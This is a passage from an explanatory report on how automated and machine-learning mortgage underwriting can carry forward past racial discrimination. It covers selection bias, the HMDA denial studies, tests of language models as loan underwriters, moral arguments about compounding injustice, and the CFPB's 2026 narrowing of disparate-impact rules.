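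Predictions for such applicants depend heavily on the type of model. Suppose the lowest score among approved borrowers is 660. A logistic regression would continue the trend it found above 660 and predict more defaults at 600. A model based on decision trees cannot continue a trend, so it would predict much the same default rate at 600 as at 660. The lender has no repayment data to check either prediction.

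What a model learns about a redlined neighborhood therefore depends on how lenders restricted credit there. If a lender refused everyone in the neighborhood, it left no outcomes for a model to learn from. If it only demanded stronger finances there than elsewhere, the borrowers it approved could make the neighborhood look safer than it was. If it turned down half the applicants at random, the approved borrowers would be typical of applicants there, and their repayment would give an accurate picture. In the example, group B's approved borrowers would then default at 20 percent, the same rate as group A's.

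Discrimination in loan terms can also cancel the reversal. Suppose the lender charges the 50 approved borrowers in group B so much more that their default rate rises from 10 to 25 percent. Group B would then look riskier than group A in the data, although the higher price caused the extra defaults. The reversal disappears once worse terms push group B's default rate above 20 percent. Rambachan and Roth leave this possibility out of their model, in which discrimination affects who gets a loan but not whether the borrower repays. But Duarte and Fonseca found that a lower score can itself lead to more defaults, which suggests that this can happen.

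### Fairness adjustments based on approved borrowers

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, study attempts to correct a model so that reliable payers have the same chance of approval in every group. They conclude that if developers check this only on past borrowers, the corrected model can still disadvantage the group that past lenders treated more harshly, which seems to contradict the reversal.

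Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 people who would repay, 25 at each score of 620, 660, 700 and 740. A past lender approved all of these people in group A but only those who scored at least 700 in group B. A developer now wants to set a score cutoff for each group that half of those who would repay will pass.

A cutoff of 700 passes half of the past borrowers in group A. The past borrowers in group B all have scores of 700 or 740, so the developer needs a cutoff of 740 to pass half of them. When the lender applies these cutoffs to everyone, it approves 50 reliable payers in group A but only 25 in group B.

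If *F* is the share of a group's reliable payers who fall below its cutoff, the remaining gap in approvals is

(*F* among A's past borrowers − *F* among all of A) − (*F* among B's past borrowers − *F* among all of B).

Here that is (50 − 50) − (50 − 75) = 25 percentage points.

A US lender could not lawfully set separate cutoffs by race, but the same problem can mislead an audit of a single cutoff. A cutoff of 700 would pass half of the reliable payers in each group, but among past borrowers it would pass half of those in group A and all of those in group B. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the cutoff favored group B and recommend a change that hurt that group.

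Kallus and Zhou prove this result under several sets of conditions. Under the strictest set, group A's approved reliable payers have lower scores than its reliable payers as a whole, while group B's have higher scores. They acknowledge that this pattern is unlikely in lending, because a sensible lender would favor higher scores in both groups. Under a weaker condition, approved reliable payers may have higher scores than reliable payers as a whole in both groups, but the difference must be larger in group B across the range of scores that includes both cutoffs. In a simulated loan example that met the weaker condition, the disadvantage appeared whenever the adjusted model approved between 58 and 95 percent of the reliable payers in its training data.

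Which group the adjusted model disadvantages can depend on who is missing from the data. Kallus and Zhou used credit card records to compare cardholders under about 32 with older ones. When they removed the 10% of people with the lowest incomes, the adjusted model could disadvantage the younger group. When they removed people based on income per dependent instead, it could disadvantage the older group. If past approvals had depended only on group membership, the problem would disappear, because each group's approved payers would have the same range of scores as its other payers.

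The two results are compatible because they concern different errors. In Rambachan and Roth's case, the lender used information missing from the data, so the model's predictions are too favorable to the group that had to meet a higher standard for approval. Kallus and Zhou mostly assume that the recorded data explain past approvals, so the predictions can be right while the cutoffs are wrong. A lender whose loan officers used both recorded scores and private impressions could produce both errors.

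Both pairs of researchers also ran tests on records of police stops in New York. Rambachan and Roth simulated police officers with different degrees of bias and found that more biased searches made a model trained on the results more favorable to Black pedestrians. Kallus and Zhou adjusted a model so that it targeted 11 percent of the innocent people of each race in the stop data. They estimated that in the city as a whole it would target 11 percent of innocent white people, 14 percent of innocent Black people and 20 percent of innocent white Hispanic people.

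### How mistakes persist in a lender's data

A lender eventually finds out when it has approved too many people, because they default, but not when it has refused too many. The reversal in the first example would therefore tend to correct itself. After the model approved all 100 people in group B and 20 of them defaulted, the combined data would include 25 defaults among 150 loans. The predicted risk would rise from 10 to 16.7 percent, above the lender's cutoff of 15 percent.

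When a lender overestimates a group's risk, the mistake can last indefinitely. Suppose the group's true risk of default is 10 percent, but 4 of the lender's first 20 borrowers from that group default. Four or more defaults would happen by chance about 13 percent of the time. The lender now estimates the risk at 20 percent and stops lending to the group, so it never gets the data that would correct the estimate.

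Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated this process with loan data from Taiwan, China and the United States. They trained a model on a random sample of borrowers and used it to judge a new batch of applicants. They then added only the approved applicants to the data, retrained the model, and repeated these steps. The model's accuracy fell slightly over time, but its precision (the share of approved applicants who repaid) and recall (the share of reliable payers it approved) improved. The researchers call these improvements an illusion because the data left out more and more people whom the model had wrongly refused.

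A later paper, *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026), reports that accuracy rose while recall fell sharply. It focuses on catching defaulters, so it may define recall differently from the earlier paper, but that would not explain why accuracy also moved in the opposite direction. According to both papers, some of a lender's measures can improve while its decisions get worse. For example, if 95 percent of approved borrowers repay, a model that approves everyone is 95 percent accurate on that data but catches no defaulters.

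Retraining can also improve a model. Kozodoi and colleagues ran a similar simulation with artificial data for 500 rounds, and the model trained only on approved applicants gradually improved as its data grew. But it never caught up with a model trained on every applicant's outcome. On average, the default rate among the people it approved was about 6 percentage points higher than among those the other model approved.

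A lender could break the cycle by deliberately approving some people it would normally refuse. In the 2026 experiments, approving 2 to 5 percent of refused applicants was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. Choosing these applicants carefully can make the checks more informative. In a separate experiment, Mansouri hid the known repayment outcomes of a set of loans, then revealed about 16 percent of them. Choosing the most informative cases removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty Mansouri was measuring, while choosing at random removed 16 percent.

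Experimental approvals could be expensive when the loans are large. In the earlier example, a lender gains $5,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $45,000 on one that fails. If 30 percent of refused applicants would default, the lender would lose an average of $10,000 on each experimental loan. Approving 2 percent of 10,000 refused applicants would cost the lender $2 million and leave 60 borrowers with a default on their credit files.

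### How refusals affect a person's credit file

Refusals can also keep people's credit files sparse. Whether this makes a gap between groups permanent depends on what happens when people apply again.

Suppose people without a credit history apply for a card once a year until they get one. In the first year, lenders approve 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. The table shows the share of each group still without a card in two scenarios, one where each group's approval rate stays the same and one where each refusal halves a person's chance the next time.

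| Years of applying | Same chance each year: A | Same chance each year: B | Chance halves after each refusal: A | Chance halves after each refusal: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 16% | 36% | 28% | 48% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% | 21% | 40% |

If a refusal has no lasting effect, the gap shrinks from 20 to 7 percentage points in five years and eventually disappears. If refusals make later refusals more likely, the gap is still 19 points after five years. The second case could occur if applications lower people's scores, or if people who have been turned down stop applying.

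Actual credit records suggest that exclusion from first accounts is not the main reason the racial gap in credit scores persists. In Bakker and colleagues' data, the gap lasted to age 60 even though Black and white people were about equally likely to have a credit file by 30. Because the gap comes mostly from late payments, it will shrink by itself only if the two groups' new payment records become more similar, which may not happen while one group has less money to cover an unexpected bill.

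The seven-year limit on reporting missed payments can help a person recover from a default. But if lenders refused her new credit during those years, her file may show few on-time payments once the default is removed.

Removing negative information can also affect other borrowers. Suppose 90 people have a 5 percent risk of default and 10 people who defaulted in the past have a 25 percent risk. If the old defaults were the only difference between their files, removing them would make all 100 people look alike, with an average risk of 7 percent. A lender with a cutoff of 10 percent would then approve the 10 people it used to refuse, while a lender with a cutoff of 6 percent would refuse everyone, including the 90 people it used to approve.

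## How much of the gap automated lending decisions pass on

To measure how much of a racial gap automated lending passes on, researchers would need four records for every application: everything the lender knew about the applicant and the house, the software's recommendation, the lender's final decision, and whether the borrower repaid. Without everything the lender knew, they can't tell whether two applicants were alike. Without the recommendation, they can't separate the software's effect on refusals from that of staff, who can overrule it. Without repayment records, they can't tell whether the software predicted the risk accurately.

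No published study of US mortgages appears to have all four. The closest has the recommendation, the decision and most of the application. Several better-known studies have only the decision and part of the application.

### The software's recommendation and the lender's decision

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses the confidential version of HMDA data, which includes credit scores and the automated systems' recommendations. It covers nearly 9 million applications for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages from 2018 and 2019, all of which went through one of three systems, run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHA. None of the systems may consider race or neighborhood.

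Lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants. The software did not recommend approval for 14 percent of Black applicants and 5 percent of white applicants. Black applicants had an average credit score of 685, compared with 726 for white applicants. They also wanted to borrow a larger share of the house's value (91 percent against 83) and had higher debt payments relative to their income (43 percent against 38).

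The table shows how the gap between Black and white applicants shrinks as the researchers compare people who are more alike.

| Applicants compared | Gap in lenders' denials | Gap in the software's negative recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.1 points | 8.5 points |
| Same recommendation from the software | 4.3 points | – |
| Similar credit score, debts, down payment, income and other recorded factors (for lenders' denials, also the same recommendation) | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |

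If every lender had followed the software, the gap would have narrowed only from 9.1 to 8.5 points. Software that is not given applicants' race can therefore pass on almost the whole gap, because Black applicants' recorded finances were weaker on average.

However, lenders departed from the software's recommendation for 15 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants. The figures in the table imply that a negative recommendation raised the chance of denial by roughly 56 percentage points ((9.1 − 4.3) ÷ 8.5). If lenders had always followed the recommendation, the increase would have been 100 points.

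The last 2 points could reflect discrimination by lenders, but Bhutta and colleagues think discrimination accounts for less than that. The software is not given applicants' race, so its own remaining gap of 1.5 points must come from facts that HMDA data omit, such as an applicant's savings. Lenders also see those facts, and some set stricter standards than the software does.

To test this explanation, the researchers ranked the 100 largest lenders by how often they denied white applicants with similar finances. The strictest third denied Black applicants 3.8 percentage points more often than similar white applicants, compared with 0.7 points for the most lenient third. Stricter lenders' loans also went bad less often, which suggests their standards reduced risk.

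Bias is another possible explanation, since a lender that often overrules the software makes more decisions that bias could affect. The researchers had repayment data only for each lender as a whole, so they could not check whether the Black applicants whom strict lenders refused were riskier.

Even so, the remaining gap is much smaller than the 8 points that Munnell and colleagues found for Black and Hispanic applicants in the early 1990s, using similarly detailed records. In their study published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, Bhutta and colleagues again put the remaining gaps for minority applicants at 1 to 2 points.

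Some unequal treatment would not appear in these figures. The sample excludes applications that people withdrew or never completed. Bhutta and colleagues compared the number of credit checks with the number of applications to look for signs that lenders discouraged minority customers from applying, and found no consistent pattern. But their credit-check data covered people who already had a mortgage, so the test provides little evidence about first-time buyers. They did find that Black borrowers had to redo paperwork because of delays more often than other borrowers with similar loans and finances.

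### What a small remainder can hide

Recorded factors account for 7.1 points, or 78 percent, of the 9.1-point gap in lenders' denials. This means lenders treated people with similar records similarly, but it doesn't explain why the records differed.

Suppose a lender denies every applicant with a down payment below 10 percent and approves everyone else. If 10 percent of applicants in group A and 20 percent in group B fall below that cutoff, the denial gap is 10 percentage points. Among applicants with the same down payment, the gap is zero, even if every shortfall in group B was caused by a grandparent losing her savings on a land contract.

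Bhutta and colleagues limit their study to whether lenders treat similar applicants differently. They say that differences in recorded risk may come partly from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the job market, or from the lasting effects of past unequal treatment.

The share of those 7.1 points that comes from past discrimination could therefore be large or small. To estimate it, researchers would have to know what applicants' scores, savings and debts would have been without that discrimination, and no one has measured that. Even when lenders treat equal scores equally, the scores may be less informative for minority applicants, because they contain more noise.

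### The Markup's analysis and the lenders' reply

Most researchers cannot get the confidential data. For The Markup's 2021 investigation, Martinez used public records of about 2.4 million applications for conventional home-purchase loans, which the government does not insure. The analysis compared applicants with similar incomes, debts, loan sizes, down payments and other factors. Nationally, lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny Black applicants as similar white applicants. In the Chicago area they were 2.5 times as likely, the widest gap among the ten largest metropolitan areas.

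These figures are odds ratios, which somewhat overstate the ratio of denial rates. If lenders denied 8 percent of white applicants, odds 1.8 times as high would mean they denied 13.5 percent of similar Black applicants, a gap of 5.5 percentage points.

The Mortgage Bankers Association complained that the analysis lacked credit scores and left out FHA loans, which serve people with lower scores and small down payments.

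The records in a newer study, *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026), have the same gap. The study covers more than 30 million home-purchase applications from 2018 to 2024. Lenders denied 27.2 percent of Black applicants and 12.1 percent of white applicants. Among similar applicants at the same lender, the difference in denial rates was 7.8 percentage points.

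| Study | Loans and years | Credit scores? | Black–white gap among similar applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez | Conventional purchase loans, 2019 | No | Odds of denial 1.8 times as high |
| García and Garriga | Purchase loans, 2018–2024 | No | 7.8 points |
| Bhutta and colleagues | Purchase and refinance loans, 2018–2019 | Yes | 2.0 points |

The objection about credit scores is largely right. Without scores, a researcher compares applicants who look alike in the public file but looked different to the lender. But scores may not account for the whole difference between 7.8 and 2.0 points, because the samples also differ. Bhutta and colleagues studied only applications that went through the main software systems, and applications without a recommendation from these systems are much more likely to be denied. The objection about FHA loans matters less, since the confidential data show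 similar remaining gaps across loan programs. The comparison doesn't settle what happened in Chicago, where the gap in the public data was unusually wide.

García and Garriga found that a threshold in applicants' debt payments also affects how much of a gap lenders pass on. Denial rates barely changed as those payments rose from 20 to 50 percent of income, then jumped by 15 to 17 percentage points at 50 percent. When interest rates rose, more applicants crossed that threshold, and the overall denial rate went from 12.2 percent in 2021 to 15.7 percent in 2023.

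The Chicago buyer who wants to borrow $216,000 would pay about $911 a month over 30 years at 3 percent interest and $1,437 at 7 percent. If she earns $5,000 a month and her other debts and housing costs come to $1,200, the higher rate raises her total payments from 42 to 53 percent of her income, even though her credit file is the same. A group whose payments are already closer to the lenders' limit on this percentage will lose more approvals when rates rise, even if lenders apply the same limit to everyone.

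### From a 1930s boundary to a present loan

No published study appears to trace the effect of a 1930s HOLC boundary through to a present-day automated decision. *Redlining and U.S. Residential Mortgage Market Pricing* (Ellul, Marques-Ibanez and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It uses confidential HMDA data from 2018 to 2021 to compare similar borrowers in neighboring census tracts on opposite sides of the old lines.

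Rejection rates were 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points higher on the lower-graded side of a boundary. Borrowers on the C side of a C–B boundary also paid interest rates that were 0.015 to 0.02 percentage points higher and fees that were higher by 0.07 to 0.11 percent of the loan. For a $216,000 mortgage, that comes to about $32 to $43 a year in interest and a one-time $151 to $238 in fees. Race made a larger difference than the boundary did, with rejection rates 3.1 to 3.5 percentage points higher for minority applicants wherever they lived.

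Even these small estimates of the boundary's effect may be too high. Cragun and Barnett (2025) found that homeownership already differed greatly very close to HOLC's lines in 1940, before the grades could have had much effect. They conclude that boundary comparisons often severely overestimate the effects of redlining. Ellul and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching neighborhoods on their 1930s characteristics, though unrecorded differences may remain.

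All the loans in the study had gone through automated underwriting, but the published results cover lenders' rejections and prices, not the software's recommendations. The researchers also compared borrowers who had similar credit scores and were borrowing a similar share of the house's value. The comparison therefore leaves out any effect redlining had by lowering a family's credit scores or savings.

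Adding the recommendations to this design would not solve the problem. The software cannot use the neighborhood, so it should treat identical applicants on both sides of a line alike. To look for an inherited effect, researchers would have to let applicants' finances differ across the line, then work out how much of the difference began with the grades. They would also have to trace families who had moved away.

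### Training a model on past approvals

Some researchers train their own models on HMDA data and look for gaps in the predictions. In *Algorithmic Lending Bias*, Sarwal and Islam (2024) present their results as evidence that redlining still influences modern algorithms. They measured fairness partly by comparing groups' approval rates, and found that methods like reweighting the training data could greatly reduce the disparities.

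Suppose lenders approved 82 of 100 Black applicants and 92 of 100 white applicants, or 87 percent overall. To reweight the data, a developer could count each approval of a Black applicant as 87/82 of a case and each refusal as 13/18, and adjust the white applicants' cases in the same way. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 87 percent in the training data, and a model trained on this data would tend to produce a smaller gap in approval rates.

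The model would learn the same weights whether the ten extra refusals came from prejudice or from accurate judgments of risk. Researchers can train a model on HMDA data to show that past approvals contain a pattern that software will repeat, and that a developer can weaken that pattern. But the data contain neither the repayment records needed to show that the refusals were mistakes nor the HOLC grades needed to show that redlining caused them.

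Tenev's experiment with simulated bias avoids part of this problem because the amount of bias is known. Altering the decisions raised the denial rate for Hispanic applicants from 9.5 to 19.3 percent. The model trained on the altered decisions denied 17.3 percent, so it reproduced about four-fifths of the added bias.

In a further test, Tenev imitated redlining by refusing applicants in the census tracts with the largest Hispanic shares. The model's data included the county but not the tract, yet it still refused many of the same people. These results apply to models that copy past decisions, not to those that predict repayment.

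### Machine learning models and online lenders

In a standard reference on newer lending technology, Fuster and colleagues (2022) examined what would happen if mortgage lenders replaced simpler statistical models with machine learning. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) reports their finding that interest rates would differ more between groups, with white and Asian borrowers gaining more than Black and Hispanic ones. Bhutta and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that better prediction could slightly reduce gaps in denials.

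Both things can happen at once. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent and charges riskier borrowers more. The old model predicts a risk of 5 percent for everyone in group A and half of group B, and 11 percent for the other half of group B. The lender approves all of group A and half of group B, and charges them all the same price.

A more precise model then predicts a risk of 9 percent for half the people at 11 percent and 13 percent for the rest. The lender now approves 75 percent of group B, which halves the approval gap. But the newly approved borrowers are riskier and pay more, so the average predicted risk among group B's approved borrowers rises to 6.3 percent and a price gap appears. Hurlin and colleagues also mention a less benign possibility, that a flexible model combines permitted information in ways that reveal a person's race.

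The other standard reference is a study by Bartlett and colleagues that compares lending by people and by algorithms. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a 2019 summary of an early version, reports that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6 percent more often than comparable white applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Hurlin and colleagues report that the published version found similar racial gaps in interest rates at online and traditional lenders.

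Later evidence on denials is mixed. Bhutta and colleagues object that the denial estimates in the published version did not account for credit scores. In their own data for 2018 and 2019, the remaining gap for Black applicants was about 3.9 points at online lenders, compared with 2.0 points at others. But *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* links automated underwriting to smaller gaps in access to loans and slightly larger gaps in cost. The software may not be the cause of the smaller access gaps, since lenders may rely on it more for straightforward applications.

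Estimates of the price gap depend on which costs researchers count. Borrowers can often pay more upfront for a lower interest rate, so comparing rates alone can mislead. Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained gaps in origination fees of only $40 for Black borrowers and $80 for Hispanic borrowers on a $200,000 loan. Ellul and colleagues, who also counted discount points, appraisals and other costs, found that minority borrowers paid $400 to $600 more in fees on a loan of that size, or 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the loan amount.

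### Language models as underwriters

According to *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), some firms have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to help loan officers handle mortgage applications. Researchers usually test such models with pairs of applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's race. Differences in credit files or house prices therefore cannot explain a difference in the model's answers. These experiments test for a new source of unequal treatment, but they do not measure the effects of past discrimination that reach lenders through financial records.

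In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real loan applications from 2022 and made versions of each with three credit scores and two races. When the application listed the applicant as Black, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was 8.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approval and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. The approval gap was 13.3 points for applicants with a credit score of 654.

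The researchers found disparities even when the only sign of race was a name or a city. They found similar patterns across eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell to 0.14 percentage points. They ran the main experiment in April 2024, so the results are for models that are now several generations old.

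Bowen and colleagues also had repayment records for a separate set of approved loans, in which Black and white borrowers fell behind about equally often. After the researchers accounted for credit risk, the interest rates the model suggested were similar for both groups when its input left out race, but higher for Black borrowers when race was included. Differences in repayment therefore did not justify the higher interest rates, at least among people whom lenders had approved.

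The results depend heavily on the information the model receives. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), racial gaps appeared in 51 percent of the credit-score cases tested with a simple prompt. The gaps were generally smaller when the prompt included more financial information, such as income and the size of the loan relative to the house's value.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found no racial gap in approvals. They gave openly available models 1,500 pairs of applications with full financial details, in which only the names suggested race. One of the models, the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, was also tested in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, where interest rates differed when race was stated explicitly. The different results may therefore reflect how the tests were designed more than progress in the models. Tripathy and Buckmann also found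 that the models' internal calculations still distinguished Black from white names, and they argue that equal approvals are not enough to show that a model is safe to use.

Lenders might also give these systems tasks other than approval. On realistic questions about mortgage files, the best commercial model that Toles and colleagues tested scored 80.8 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall. The models also showed systematic bias in whether they treated applicants with non-English names as foreign. Such a mistake could lead a lender to ask for extra documents. When applicants' finances did not explain a denial, lenders in Bhutta and colleagues' data often cited incomplete applications or unverified information.

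## When an inherited disparity counts as discrimination

Suppose the Chicago buyer is Black and a lender's software estimates her risk of default at 12 percent. The lender refuses anyone above 10 percent. The software does not use race, and its predictions are equally accurate for every group. The buyer's risk is high because she has little saved. That is partly because her grandparents lost their money on a land contract, and partly because employers passed her over for better jobs because of her race.

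No lender could know all of this about a real applicant, but the assumption lets us ask whether the refusal is wrong even though the data and the prediction are right.

### The argument that the refusal wrongs her

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that people have a moral reason not to "compound" an earlier injustice. Applied to the buyer, the argument runs as follows:

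1. The buyer has suffered an injustice.
2. The injustice left her with less money.
3. The lender refuses her because she has less money.
4. The refusal makes the harm worse, because she now loses the house as well.
5. Anyone who acts on the effects of an injustice, and thereby makes the harm worse, has a moral reason not to.
6. In this case nothing outweighs that reason.

It follows that the lender should not refuse her.

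Hellman's clearest example is life insurance. A woman whose partner has abused her is more likely to die in the coming year, so an accurate premium makes her pay more because she was abused. Hellman thinks insurers should not do this. Hellman is more cautious about loans and allows that the reason against adding to an earlier wrong may decide only marginal cases.

The earlier figures, a $5,000 gain on a repaid loan and a $45,000 loss on a failed one, show what "marginal" could mean. Lending to the buyer, who has a 12 percent risk of default, would cost the lender an average of $1,000 (0.12 × 45,000 − 0.88 × 5,000). Lending to someone with a 30 percent risk would cost it an average of $10,000. A moral reason strong enough to justify the smaller loss might not justify the larger one.

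The argument is harder to apply to redlining than to recent discrimination. In Hellman's own lending example, employers turned a man named Darnell away because of his race, so he is plainly the victim. In the land contract example, the people wronged were the buyer's grandparents. Counting her as a victim too requires a further premise, for example that someone owed her grandparents compensation and their heirs inherited the claim.

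Hellman does not require proof that injustice caused an applicant's circumstances. A lender should act on the best evidence it has, and its reason to avoid compounding an injustice is weaker when the injustice is less likely to be the cause. That reason would be weak if the lender knew only that an applicant lived in an area once graded D, since her family might have arrived last year.

The argument would still apply if the data were more accurate. When a biased manager gives a good worker a poor review, correcting the review removes the problem, but the buyer's low savings are already recorded correctly.

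### What the lender can say in reply

The lender can answer that it treated the buyer as it treats everyone with a 12 percent risk. Suppose a white applicant has the same risk because a parent's illness used up the family's savings. If the lender approves her and refuses the buyer, it treats two equally risky people differently. Hellman is open to the idea that it is also wrong to compound misfortune. But if it is, the lender has a reason to approve almost anyone whose poor finances are not their own fault, and the argument is no longer specifically about discrimination.

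In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), the Harvard law professor Benjamin Eidelson disputes the fifth step. He argues that an insurer that charges a woman more because of past abuse is using the abuse itself, while a lender that looks at savings is using something that would predict repayment even in a world without discrimination. He therefore sees no sense in which the lender takes part in the old wrong. He agrees that we should hesitate to make badly off people worse off, but says this concern applies to people who were unlucky as well as those who were wronged. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, also questions Hellman's formulation of the duty. Hellman replied to Eidelson that they may simply have different intuitions.

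Eidelson's distinction supports using some lending criteria more than others. A borrower's savings would matter to a lender whatever the history. But suppose a model uses the fact that people from one neighborhood default more often, and they do so only because lenders once withheld credit there. Without that history the information would be useless to the lender, so using it is closer to charging a woman more for having been abused.

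Eidelson objects to accurate scores for a different reason. When race is closely tied to wealth and opportunity, people start to treat race as a sign of other traits, and those who are worse off have fewer contacts who can help them. Accurate decisions preserve this pattern because they give more opportunities to people who already have them. On this view it doesn't matter how the pattern arose, so nobody has to trace the buyer's family history. But the refusal need not wrong her personally. The harm is to society, and approving her is worthwhile only if it helps to change the pattern.

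A loan may harm a borrower who cannot repay it. Eidelson describes a bank that relaxes its criteria to reach less advantaged borrowers, many of whom then default and lose their homes. The stricter criteria might have been better for these borrowers, despite producing a larger racial gap in approvals.

How much weight the danger of failed loans deserves depends on the applicants' risk. If a lender approves 100 people with a 12 percent risk of default, about 88 will repay and 12 will default. The group gains overall unless a default hurts a borrower more than about seven times as much as a successful loan helps one (88 ÷ 12). At a 30 percent risk, the group loses if a default hurts more than about 2.3 times as much (70 ÷ 30). The danger is therefore a strong argument against approving very risky applicants, but a weaker one against approving the buyer.

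The lender can also argue that repairing the harm is the government's job, since the lender did not cause the buyer's losses. If it alone accepts riskier borrowers, it must absorb the cost or raise its prices and lose customers to competitors. A public grant toward the buyer's down payment would lower the risk of lending to her, whereas asking the lender to overlook that risk would not.

Hellman accepts the point about competition and suggests that a law may have to bind all insurers at once. Many states have passed such laws for victims of domestic abuse. But Hellman separates the duty to compensate victims from the duty not to make their situation worse. Although the lender may be right that taxpayers should pay to repair the harm, its refusal to lend would still add to that harm until they do.

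### How the two legal tests apply

American courts have sometimes considered how a disparity arose. In 1969 a federal appeals court barred a company's seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs, because it carried earlier discrimination into the present. The court allowed an exception for what safety and efficiency required. Hellman's *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* draws on this case. The two tests that courts apply to lending today mostly concern the lender's current conduct.

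The buyer would probably lose a claim of disparate treatment, because the software ignores race and the lender did not choose its criteria in order to exclude Black applicants. The lender also could not raise its cutoff to 12 percent for Black applicants only, because that would be disparate treatment.

Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, a claim has three stages:

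- The applicant identifies a specific policy and shows that it disproportionately harms a protected group.
- The lender shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
- The applicant shows that the lender refused to use a less discriminatory alternative.

Suppose the lender uses its score to approve 600 of 1,000 Black applicants and 800 of 1,000 white applicants. The Black approval rate is 75 percent of the white rate, below the 80 percent benchmark often cited in employment cases. In lending cases, however, higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants. That comparison can be circular, because the disparity disappears if the lender defines "qualified" as having a high enough score.

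If the case reached the second stage, the lender would argue that its score predicts default. This defense has worked well. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2022 that nobody had successfully challenged credit scores on grounds of disparate impact. Regulators had interpreted business need fairly broadly, and lenders could credibly argue that scores led them to approve more minority applicants than other methods did.

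The buyer's best chance is at the third stage. Suppose a score that also uses rent payments predicts default equally well, costs no more, and approves 680 of the Black applicants and 800 of the white ones. The lender's current score is accurate, but the lender could control its losses equally well with the alternative. If the lender knew about the alternative and refused to switch, it could be liable. If the alternative led to many more defaults, the lender would have a good defense.

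The land contract does not affect the result of this test, which depends on whether the lender ignored a fairer score that worked as well. The buyer need not show that her grandparents lost anything, and she could still lose after proving every detail of her family's history if no such score existed. Hellman nevertheless thinks the test suits the moral argument, because it rules out practices that compound injustice without a good enough reason.

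### The CFPB's 2026 rule

The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), rejects disparate impact under that act. The agency published the rule on April 22, and it took effect on July 21. The agency received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. The table compares the old and new rules.

| | Before July 21, 2026 | Since then |
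|---|---|---|
| Neutral criteria with unequal effects | Could be illegal unless they met a business need that less harmful means could not meet as well | Legal under the act, unless the lender intends them as a stand-in for race or another protected trait |
| Discouraging applicants | Covered acts and practices as well as words | Covers only words and images directed at applicants or possible applicants |
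| For-profit lending programs for underserved groups | Could require participants to share a race or sex | Cannot use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies |

The CFPB's main reason is the wording of the act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, relying heavily on a phrase that forbids making housing "otherwise" unavailable because of race. The CFPB reads that phrase as referring to results and finds nothing like it in the credit law. It also argues that the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, relied only on records of what Congress had discussed.

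A 1976 Senate report supports the view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, since it told courts and agencies that they could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Opponents of the CFPB's narrower reading also point out that the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a second part of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and, like the credit law, has no wording about results. The CFPB replies that this part contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless unless the Fair Housing Act covered disparate impact, and that the credit law has no such exemption.

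The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear lawsuits will take race into account to even out their results, which could raise constitutional problems. Some commenters objected that the bureau gave no examples of lenders doing this. Others said that disparate impact matters most for automated lending, where intent is hard to prove. The bureau answered that disparate impact liability could burden developers and hinder the use of AI to expand credit.

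Under the new rule, a lender that picks a ZIP code in order to exclude Black applicants still breaks the law. But a model can find a combination of permitted inputs that closely tracks race without anyone intending it. On the bureau's reading, the lender is not liable under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for using that model, even if an equally accurate one would produce a smaller racial disparity. Commenters asked the bureau to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own decisions, but it declined to add any guidance.

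Courts may not accept this reading. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit law covers disparate impact. According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court later threw out one of the first two decisions on other grounds. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges must interpret statutes for themselves and need not defer to an agency. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes the outcome as unclear.

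Special purpose credit programs are designed to reach groups that ordinary credit standards leave out. The limits on these programs affect lenders that want to act on an argument like Hellman's. A for-profit lender could once offer such a program to Black first-time buyers, but no longer can. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it may still use some other protected traits, such as age or religion, but must show that, without the program, each participant would not get the credit because of that trait. It must also explain in writing why the program could not work without using the trait.

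### Townstone and the ban on discouragement

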